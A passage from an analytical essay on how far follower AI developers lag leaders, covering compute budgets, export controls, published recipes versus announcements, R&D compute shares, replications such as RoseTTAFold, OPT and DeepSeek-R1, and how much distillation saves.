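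A follower on a fixed budget does much worse than one whose spending stays at a fixed ratio to the leader's. At γ = 0.454 and with the leader's spending growing 3.57-fold a year, the follower's horizon as a share of the leader's falls by 44% every year and is under 6% after five years. This decline could end abruptly, however. In its original paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expects that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon, meaning it could complete tasks of any length that humans can do. Once both developers had such a model, their time horizons would no longer differ, and any gap between them would have to be measured some other way.

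### What could keep the gap open

On a measure with an upper limit, a follower can take many years to catch up, and the leader may pull further ahead in the meantime. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a gap that starts and ends at zero has to widen before it narrows. A government that sees a widening gap therefore can't conclude that the measure has no upper limit, and one that sees a narrowing gap may only be seeing scores on a single benchmark approach the maximum.

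Some contests reward only the best model. If a government awards a contract to the highest-scoring system, the leader wins every time, even when its advantage is too small to notice in use. The theorems don't cover such rewards, because the rewards depend on both developers' ability and not on one developer's compute. When chance affects the result, the expected reward depends on the win rate, so a leader with a small advantage may expect only slightly more than half the prize.

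The assumption that everyone shares better methods matters most for the timing. Suppose the leader keeps all its new methods secret and the $1,000 follower invents none, so the follower gains only from cheaper chips. The follower's effective compute then grows 1.4-fold a year, while the leader's still grows 14-fold. The gap in loss peaks at 0.55 after 5.8 years, instead of at 0.20 after 3.3 years. It takes about 54 years to fall to 0.05, compared with 13 years when the follower gets the methods too. Fogelson and colleagues are right that some shared progress is enough for convergence in the long run, but without shared methods, convergence takes too long to matter for most decisions.

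Evidence from Anthropic suggests that secrecy is a real concern. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a review for which METR had access to the company's internal data from August to October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, saying it could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate, but the reason for the redactions suggests that Anthropic thinks it has methods its rivals lack.

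Some methods also help large training runs more than small ones. Fogelson and colleagues treat this as faster growth in the leader's spending, which delays convergence on bounded measures but does not prevent it.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute convergence to models getting closer to a fixed target, the distribution of human text, but they raise two doubts about this account. First, reinforcement learning and synthetic data change the target, and can teach a model skills it could not learn from any amount of human text. Second, a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that had mastered it might have only a slightly lower loss than one that hadn't. These objections weaken the case for using loss as the measure, especially for the reasoning models that have driven recent progress.

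### Compute limits as delay

Restrictions on a rival's compute, such as American export controls on AI chips, can preserve a lasting gap if a capability is unbounded in the terms that matter. If it is bounded, Fogelson and colleagues conclude that the restrictions delay the rival but don't limit what it can eventually do. This requires the rival's effective compute to keep growing exponentially, even if at a slower rate.

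With the growth factors in the $1,000 example, a rival on a fixed budget would reach the leader's year-5 level after 9.7 years, a delay of 4.7 years. If the restrictions also deny it better chips, so that only its methods improve, it would need 12.8 years. A rival that smuggles chips or copies the leader's models would need less time.

The value of a delay depends on the type of harm. Some harms need only a fixed level of ability, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Many developers will eventually reach that level if efficiency keeps improving, and a better model adds little beyond that point. Other harms depend on quantities that have no upper limit or are relative to an opponent, such as how many targets an attacker can hit or how quickly it adapts to active defenders. The outcome in these cases depends on the balance between attack and defence,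 and the spread of a capability could help either side.

Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window", similar to Heim and Pilz's critical period, in which regulators can concentrate on the few developers that have a large advantage. They add that small groups can also accumulate power during this window. Once it ends, safety depends on a large population of capable models. Fogelson and colleagues observe that such a population is alarming if one misaligned model can cause a catastrophe, but may be protective if many well-behaved models can defend against a few bad ones.

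Limits on training compute also become less effective as methods improve. American and European rules focused on models trained with more than 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP respectively, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to look at data, algorithms and research breakthroughs as well. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an international ban on training runs above a set amount of compute. He cites estimates of catch-up algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If governments set the limit at a tenth of what a dangerous model needs today, developers could train one within the limit after about 25 months at the slow rate or 7 months at the fast one. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters of chips, and Barnett thinks the approach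 would fail if a single consumer chip became enough. He therefore argues that governments would also need to restrict some AI research if they wanted to hold back progress for more than a few months.

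## What does a follower save by knowing that something works, or how it was done?

In the calculations so far, the follower gets better methods for free, either at once or after a delay. A real follower has to work out what the leader did and get it running on its own chips. The cost depends on how much the leader has revealed. A leader may only announce a result, from which the follower learns that something is possible, or it may publish a full recipe, including the model's design, the training settings and the data.

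An announcement removes the risk of a dead end, and a recipe also removes the search over designs. Suppose a developer is choosing among research directions, each with a probability p of being sound. Every direction has D candidate designs. In a sound direction exactly one of them works, and in an unsound direction none does. If the developer tests one design after another until something works, the expected number of tests is

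$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,D + \frac{D+1}{2}$$

where (1−p)D/p is the cost of the dead ends and (D+1)/2 is the search within the sound direction. With p = 1/4 and D = 20, that comes to 70.5 tests. A follower that knows which direction is sound expects to need 10.5, and a follower with the recipe needs one.

These numbers are invented, but they show that an announcement saves the most when the result is surprising. If everyone already expected the direction to work, with p = 0.9, the announcement would save only about 17% of the tests, and the recipe would save nearly all the rest. News of a surprising result also keeps a follower going after 15 failed designs, when a developer without the news might have given up. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which one developer's breakthrough convinces the others that they can do it too.

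### How much of the cost is search

The tests use compute, and developers spend far more on them than on the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Zhipu, which had to disclose their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Its measure of research and development (R&D) compute covers the final training runs that produce released models, along with experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The last column is the product of the paper's figures.

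| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on R&D compute, but only 15 times as much on final runs. For Zhipu the ratios are 23 and 18. If R is the ratio of the two developers' R&D budgets and φ is the share that each puts into final runs, the ratio of their training compute is

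$$r = R\,\frac{\varphi_{\text{leader}}}{\varphi_{\text{follower}}}$$

provided that both pay the same price per operation. A follower that can skip experiments can therefore train a larger model than its budget suggests. The table takes a follower with a tenth of the leader's R&D budget and a leader that splits its spending as OpenAI did. The lag uses the earlier growth rate of 15-fold a year in effective compute.

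| Follower's share for final runs | Training compute ratio r | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% (same as the leader) | 10 | 10 |
| 12.3% (Zhipu) | 7.8 | 9 |
| 22.6% (MiniMax) | 4.2 | 6 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 3 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the most a recipe could save a follower. A follower that never had to experiment would match the leader's training compute with a tenth of the leader's budget, though it could never get ahead of what it copied. No company in the data is close to this.

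Denain and Wu expected followers to put a larger share into final runs because they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax fits that prediction but Zhipu doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. MiniMax's figure also depends on Hailuo 02, a video model that they estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind those models.

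The OpenAI figure is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI, it rests on investor documents that gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. The split may have changed since then, as Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The share of spending that goes to experiments also overstates their share of operations, because chips sit idle more often between small runs than during a long one.

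### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

Protein researchers who followed DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had an outline of its method but not full instructions. DeepMind presented the system in late 2020 at CASP14, a contest in which teams predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and it beat every other entry by a wide margin. The talk described five features of the system, including an attention mechanism (which lets a network relate distant parts of its input) and training of the whole network at once, from the protein's sequence to its final shape. The talk left out the exact architecture, the loss functions and the details of training.

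*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) describes how a University of Washington group built on that outline. They tried many ways of passing information between the parts of a network. A version with two tracks, one for the protein's sequence and one for the distances between its building blocks, clearly beat their own earlier system. Adding a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, which AlphaFold 2 didn't have, improved the results further. They published the resulting system, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, about seven months after the contest and on the same day as DeepMind's full paper.

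RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. Its average TM-score, which measures how well a predicted shape matches the real one, was 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, according to scores Epoch AI read off a chart in the paper. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10^21. The training lasted four weeks, so most of the seven months went on other work, including the search for a design that DeepMind had already found.

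Missing knowledge was probably only one reason for the ten-point shortfall. Baek and colleagues also list memory limits that kept their networks small, possible differences in architecture and loss, and the compute used for each prediction. DeepMind reported using several chips for days on a single protein, whereas RoseTTAFold made one pass through its network. The RoseTTAFold group had also come second at CASP14, and a less experienced team would have gained less from the same talk.

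### GPT-3 and its replications

In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier studied how quickly other developers reproduced GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, but Meta completed OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself, after 23 months.

Cottier concludes that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and compute, but lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and that scaling them up would bring predictable gains. He estimates that without OpenAI's papers another developer would have taken about six months to discover either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. For everyone else the main obstacle was compute, followed by expertise, and an announcement provides neither.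 Seven months is a short time to plan, train and test a large model, so DeepMind may have started some of the work on Gopher before GPT-3 was published. If so, GPT-3 saved it less than the dates suggest.

The cost estimates are a useful check on how far a recipe reduces experiments:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, with trial and error | $49 million | $6 million |
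| Final run's share | 24% | 28% |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta knew what it was building when it replicated GPT-3, but it still spent more on trials than on the final run, in almost the same proportion as OpenAI. The replication cost about an eighth as much as the original, largely because Meta used better chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. The four-point difference between the two companies' shares of spending on trials is too small to be meaningful given how uncertain the estimates are, with a 90% interval for GPT-3's total cost of $15 million to $130 million.

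A follower also needs skill to use a published recipe. Cottier estimates that a team with about $2 million for all its compute could have replicated GPT-3 only with the talent and hardware of the top three to seven AI developers. With $10 million, about four people with a couple of years' experience with billion-parameter models, individually or collectively, would have been enough, because they could afford to fail more often. Compute and expertise can partly substitute for each other here, so a follower short of both gains least from a published paper.

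### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, but not how it had done so. DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 in January 2025, and other developers followed within months. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and, speculatively, o1's at 4 × 10^25. If these estimates are right, R1 came close to o1 on at least some benchmarks with a tenth of the training compute.

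Most of the apparent tenfold saving between o1 and R1 comes from DeepSeek having pretrained a good base model with relatively little compute, rather than from knowing that reasoning models work. Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that post-training added little. In its breakdown of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that post-training for the o-series took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. The o1 estimate is therefore mostly GPT-4o's pretraining. R1 also started from a finished base model, DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek pretrained before it could have learned much from o1.

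o1 did save its followers time. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and finds it plausible. It adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real lag was longer than two weeks.

A developer can apply reinforcement learning to a model it already has, but a new architecture or a better data mix only helps in the next pretraining run, which takes months. Post-training methods should therefore spread faster than pretraining methods, and a leader whose advantage lies in post-training should keep it for less time.

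### What open recipes leave out

*The Smol Training Playbook*, which the AI company Hugging Face published in October 2025, is one of the most detailed accounts of how to train a language model. It warns that published research makes training look straightforward because reports show only what worked. In the example with 20 designs, a typical paper would name the one that works and leave out the 19 that fail. A follower that changes anything, such as the model's size or the chips, may have to find out for itself which of the others fail.

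SmolLM3, the model behind the playbook, is one of the few open projects with a published figure for the compute used in experiments. *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a blog post about the playbook, reports that experiments and debugging took over 160,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). That is more than half as many as the final run took to train on 11 trillion tokens. The final run therefore used at most two thirds of the total, compared with 10% to 23% at the three companies above.

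A team that starts from published designs should need fewer experiments, and these figures are consistent with that. But they aren't fully comparable. SmolLM3's figure covers one model, while the companies' figures include basic research, failed projects and models for other purposes. SmolLM3 also wasn't an attempt to match the frontier. Even with known designs to follow, the team had to restart its training run at one point because of its own bugs.

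DeepSeek published both its methods and the cost of its final run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on better chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or worse. The paper treats this elevenfold difference as only a rough guide to DeepSeek's efficiency, since the two models differ in many ways. The reported cost leaves out the experiments, so it is a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent developing its methods.

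Copying several published methods at once also saves less compute than their separate gains suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compute each of several well-known changes saves when a developer starts from an LSTM, the kind of network that preceded the transformer (the design behind today's language models). The separate savings multiply to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes needed only 7.9 times less compute.

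### Methods that pay off only at scale

Those savings apply to small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues also trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They estimate by extrapolation that an early transformer's advantage over an LSTM is about 350-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their benchmark for 2023 budgets.

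They reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the switch to transformers and the better balance between parameters and data that the Chinchilla study introduced. For small runs, they estimate a combined gain of less than 100-fold from all changes, even after including outside estimates for data and other improvements. They conclude that developers with more compute have gained more from better methods.

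For a follower at r = 10 the size of this effect follows from two of their figures. Measured against an LSTM, the efficiency of successive transformers grows by about 63% a year while compute grows 4.1-fold. The gain therefore rises by a factor of

$$10^{\ln 1.63/\ln 4.1} \approx 2.2$$

for each tenfold increase in compute, and a leader with ten times the follower's compute gained about 2.2 times as much from the switch. But that is a gain over the LSTM. Once both developers use transformers, the follower is again a tenth of the way along the same curve, and the ratio in effective compute is still 10. The transformer's curve is steeper, so a tenfold shortfall costs more than it did before, but the difference doesn't grow every year.

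Researchers disagree about how common such methods are. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted scaling laws to historical models, concluded that changes in the slope of the curve had contributed little. Historical data make it hard to tell a steeper slope from a steady gain, because compute and methods improved together. Experiments avoid that problem, but the largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so the 350-fold figure is a long extrapolation. They also acknowledge that researchers have tuned transformers far more thoroughly than LSTMs. In their own tests, the changes to transformers since 2017 had almost no effect on the slope. A follower that already uses transformers would therefore fall only a little further behind the leader because of changes in slope, unless newer methods that they did not study, such as reinforcement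 learning, do change it.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* tested particular methods on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table shows how many times less compute each method needed than a standard model to reach the same loss. A value below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
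| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention combined | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two attention methods simplify how the model relates tokens to one another, and developers now use them in large models. A researcher who tested them only at 50 million parameters would have dropped them. The other methods helped at both sizes but helped the smaller model more, which slightly favours developers with less compute. The evidence is thin, since the runs were short and neither attention method beat the standard model even at the larger size. Their disadvantage only shrank, so evidence that they help at large scale has to come from other research.

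If a method looks useless in small tests, a developer that can only afford small tests won't discover it. The follower then learns from the leader's announcement what it could not have found through its own experiments, and the announcement is most valuable for the methods that favour the leader most. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a co-author of that paper, describes an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and notes that progress hasn't slowed although fewer developers can now afford runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading developer now uses dozens or hundreds of top chips, more than most independent researchers can get.

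Both points could hold for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, because such a follower isn't small in Josephson's sense. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* places the largest benefits of mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, above roughly 10^23 FLOP. R1 took about 40 times that much compute, and DeepSeek has used the design very successfully. Scale-dependent methods are a serious barrier for a university but a much smaller one for a company with a tenth of the leader's compute.

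### Savings that the leader gets too

Leaders also learn from followers. DeepSeek's papers are as useful to OpenAI and Google as to MiniMax, and Epoch AI notes that the leading developers still follow the academic literature. Researchers move in both directions too, but the leaders can pay more. Epoch AI puts pay for junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some of the skill that papers leave out is therefore likely to move to the leaders.

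Suppose that in one year the leader's own research multiplies its efficiency by x and the follower's research multiplies its efficiency by y. A share u of the leader's gain, measured in logarithms, reaches the follower, and a share v of the follower's gain reaches the leader. If the two sets of methods don't overlap, the ratio in effective compute after a year is

$$r' = r\,\frac{x^{1-u}}{y^{1-v}}$$

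For illustration, let x = 3, y = 1.5 and r = 10.

| What the developers share | u | v | Ratio after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Follower copies everything and keeps its own methods secret | 1 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Half of the leader's gain leaks, follower publishes everything | 0.5 | 1 | 17 |
| Half of the leader's gain leaks, follower keeps its own methods secret | 0.5 | 0 | 12 |
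| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Copying the leader's methods stops the ratio from growing but can't push it below 10. The follower's own research could push it lower, but the follower gives away those gains if it publishes. The saving on experiments therefore matters more than the saving within the final run, because a better method also reduces the compute the leader needs for its next run, but the leader can't recover the compute it spent finding that method. The leader also saves some experiments by reading the follower's papers, but it does most of the searching, so the follower saves more.

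Economists have found that companies benefit from research by others in their field. Epoch AI cites a study that found a 10% rise in R&D by firms working on similar technology raises a company's market value by 2% to 3%. Market value is a very different measure from training compute, and Epoch AI uses the figure only to argue that such effects are too small to offset a tenfold difference.

The share u has probably been falling, because leaders publish less than they used to. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back Gopher for nine, apparently in part to delay wide access to powerful models. In late 2022 he gave a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would on average become more closed about their language models. In 2023 OpenAI said almost nothing about GPT-4. Outsiders could later estimate o1's training compute only to within an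 order of magnitude, whereas DeepSeek described R1's training in a paper. Denain and Wu could study MiniMax and Zhipu only because stock market rules required the companies to publish prospectuses.

Followers have begun to hold back too. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but keeps its best ones closed, according to Epoch AI. That lowers v, which helps Alibaba against the leaders but gives other followers less to build on.

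A few secret improvements can add up to a large advantage. Josephson quotes Amodei as saying that every frontier company regularly finds improvements in compute efficiency, many of about 1.2 times, some of about 2 times and occasionally one of about 10 times. A leader that kept one 2-fold and three 1.2-fold improvements to itself would be 2 × 1.2³ ≈ 3.5 times as efficient as a follower without them. If it also had ten times the follower's compute, it would have about 35 times the effective compute. The true advantage would be lower, because gains overlap when developers combine them and rivals find some of the same improvements on their own.

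## How much compute does training on the leader's outputs save?

A leader that keeps its methods secret usually still sells access to its model. A follower can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, which gives it some of the benefit of the leader's methods without revealing them. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. Distillation helps more the further it raises the efficiency multiplier m, which measures how much compute copying saves.

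### Training on probabilities and training on answers

In ordinary pretraining, a model gets one piece of information at each position in a text, which is the token that came next. In distillation as researchers originally defined it, the student gets the teacher's probability for every possible next token. The student's loss at one position is

$$\ell = -\sum_a p(a)\,\ln q(a)$$

where p(a) is the probability the teacher gives to token a and q(a) is the student's. Ordinary training is the special case in which p is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others.

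Suppose a sentence begins "She poured herself some", and the teacher model gives "coffee" a probability of 50%, "tea" 30% and everything else 20%. Each example in ordinary text shows the student model only one next word, so the student would need to see the same opening about 2,100 times to learn the 30% to within about one percentage point, whereas the teacher's output gives it directly. The real saving is much smaller, because models generalise between similar sentences. The student also copies the teacher's mistakes, because the probabilities are only the teacher's estimates.

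Most followers use a looser method, also called distillation. They send the teacher questions and train the student, with the ordinary loss, to predict the teacher's written answers. The student again sees one token per position, but it learns more from this text than from most web text. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, point out that human solutions often leave out reflection and checking, which R1 writes out at length. The follower also chooses the questions, so it can use its tokens on the skills it wants. It can discard bad answers too, as DeepSeek did when it sampled several answers to each reasoning question and kept only the correct ones.

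Reinforcement learning gives a model much less information per answer than training on finished solutions does. The reward usually depends on whether the final result is right, so the model gets one score for thousands of tokens of reasoning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, produced about 5.3 million answers during training, based on the figures in its paper. A student model that trains on finished solutions has a target for every token and doesn't need to find the solutions by trial and error.

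### What an outside follower can obtain

With an open-weight teacher, a follower can run the model on any text and get the probability of every possible next token. The developer of a closed model typically sells only the text of its answers and, at most, the probabilities of a few likely tokens, and may hide the model's full reasoning. An outsider also can't use codistillation, which trains a small model and its larger teacher at the same time. Epoch AI notes that Meta trained some Llama 4 models this way, and that the small model then trains on as much data as the large one.

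Distilling on a teacher's probabilities takes a lot of compute even when the teacher's weights are public. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) counts the compute needed to run the teacher over every token the student trains on. By the usual approximation, running a model takes two operations per parameter per token, and training it takes six. If the teacher has ten times the student's parameters, running it takes over three times as much compute as training the student.

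Training on generated answers takes little compute because a follower needs so few of them. DeepSeek's dataset for distilling R1 had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, while DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that dataset three times takes about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of R1's training compute. Nearly all the compute used to train a distilled model therefore goes into pretraining its base, so the follower must still pretrain a base model or get one from someone else.

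Even smaller datasets can work for mathematics. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) lists datasets of up to 3.2 million solutions, but it also describes s1-32B, which was trained on just 1,000 questions with reasoning attached and beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition problems by up to 27%. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used R1's answers to 920 competition problems, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so they more likely teach it to reason at greater length with what it learned in pretraining. A follower with a weak base model would therefore probably gain less from them.

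### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek released distilled versions of R1 built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models at four sizes. Epoch AI describes these models as learning from R1's full probabilities, but Guo and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning on 800,000 samples generated by R1. A follower that could only buy R1's answers could therefore have trained them the same way. The table gives DeepSeek's own scores. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and the smaller number is the one to compare with the distilled models' sizes.

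| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

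The 32-billion-parameter student scores 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science benchmark, against R1's 71.5%. The smallest student, with a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters, scores 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It keeps most of R1's score on MATH, where R1 is close to the maximum, so on that benchmark alone it would seem to have nearly caught up. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it would seem to have learned very little.

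The dataset explains some of this difference, because 92% of its tokens were mathematics and code and about 1% came from science questions. The two smaller students started from Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, while the two larger ones started from general models. So the table overstates how well a small general model would do at mathematics after distillation.

Guo and colleagues call it remarkable that a student model with 1.5 billion parameters beat the best closed models on mathematical benchmarks. The student scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 16.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Claude scored 65.0% on GPQA Diamond, nearly twice the student's result.

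### Repeating the tests on newer problems

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the score from a single run is noisy. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran the 32-billion-parameter student many times and got AIME 2024 scores from 60% to 80%. Over the first 25 runs, the student averaged 67.4% on GPQA Diamond, five points above the figure DeepSeek reported. That would put it about four points behind R1 on science instead of nine.

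The 2025 problems better test what the students can do beyond familiar material, because they appeared after DeepSeek released the models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested the two smallest students on both years' problems. The table combines these results with the 25-run averages for the largest student and DeepSeek's own scores for R1.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Share of R1's score | AIME 2025 | Share of R1's score |
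|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | | 75% | |
| 32-billion student | 70.4% | 88% | 56.4% | 75% |
| 7-billion student | 52.3% | 66% | 39.0% | 52% |
| 1.5-billion student | 28.7% | 36% | 22.3% | 30% |

All three students keep a smaller share of R1's score on the newer problems. The size of the drop is uncertain because the differences for the two smaller students are close to the margin of error, and different teams tested R1 and its students. Still, a drop fits Epoch AI's warning that distilled models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks.

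Distillation also improved scores on the new problems. In the same retest, Alibaba's own version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.7% on the 2024 problems and 10.7% on the 2025 ones, while the distilled version scored 52.3% and 39.0%. So the follower gets a real improvement in mathematics, though a somewhat smaller one than the older benchmark suggests.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

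DeepSeek ran a more controlled comparison on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base. It trained one copy on R1's answers and another without a teacher, using over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. The copy trained on R1's answers scored higher on all four benchmarks, including 72.6% against 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 62.1% against 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size, QwQ-32B-Preview, did about as well as the copy without a teacher, so DeepSeek's reinforcement learning wasn't unusually poor.

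The saving can be roughly estimated from the smaller students. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model also beat the 32-billion-parameter copy trained without a teacher on all four benchmarks. If Alibaba pretrained both base models on the same amount of text, the smaller one took 2.3 times less compute. On the same assumption, the 7-billion-parameter student's base took 4.6 times less, but that student won only on the two mathematics benchmarks and lost on science and code. The saving is therefore at least 2.3 times on these four benchmarks, and probably below 4.6 times if the follower wants to match that copy on all of them.

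Four benchmarks for mathematics, science and coding don't cover factual recall, long documents or most office work. Researchers could test a broader range of skills by training models at several compute budgets, with and without a teacher, and scoring them on a wide index such as the ECI.

### When a teacher stops helping

Loss covers everything in a text, so experiments that measure it come closer to testing breadth. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained teachers and students of up to 12.6 billion parameters on English web text and fitted a scaling law to the results. In simplified form, the student's loss is

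$$L_S = L_T + g\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{a}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{b}}\right)^{c}$$

where L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's number of parameters, D_S is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other letters are positive. The factor g depends on how strong the teacher is compared with what the student could reach by itself. A larger student or more tokens shrink the second term, so the student's loss approaches the teacher's.

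The law implies that when a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary pretraining only up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, the follower does better by training on the text itself. If the follower would have to train a teacher for just one student, it does better to pretrain the student directly. Distillation helps followers more than leaders because a leader has already trained the teacher.

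A better teacher can also produce a worse student, which Busbridge and colleagues call the capacity gap. They find that students have more trouble imitating better teachers. A follower with a small model may therefore gain nothing from switching to the leader's strongest model. These results may not hold for frontier models. Training the largest model in the study on its largest dataset, 512 billion tokens, would have taken about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the estimate for R1. The experiments also used the teacher's output probabilities, which closed models mostly don't provide.

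### A range for m

Epoch AI also collects evidence of savings across many abilities. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which for models of equal size means a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on the saving from distillation, because distillation was only one part of the Olmo 3 pipeline. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from its larger ones, and judging by their speed, they probably have several times fewer parameters. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models often do worse on factual recall.

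| Comparison | Apparent saving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 14-billion student against 32-billion model without a teacher | at least 2.3 times | four benchmarks, one reinforcement-learning recipe |
| R1 distilled into Qwen2.5, GPQA Diamond | several-fold | one benchmark |
| R1 distilled into Qwen2.5, MATH | a hundredfold or more | one benchmark, close to its maximum |
| Olmo 3 | at most 6 times | includes gains from other methods |
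| OpenAI's mini models | several-fold | sizes guessed from speed, weaker recall |

From this evidence, m is plausibly between 2 and 6 for broad abilities and anywhere from 10 to over 100 for a narrow skill. The broad range is close to Epoch AI's tentative guess of several-fold, and Epoch AI also doubts that distillation makes up for a tenfold difference in compute. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, the broad range would cut the calculated lag from ten months to between two and seven. The range is a judgement based on five poor comparisons, two of which count parameters instead of compute, so a value outside it wouldn't be surprising.

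The multiplier may also change as leaders spend more on reinforcement learning. Suppose the leader spends q times as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, and that distillation lets the follower skip that stage and shrink its pretraining by a factor s. Then

$$m = s\,(1+q)$$

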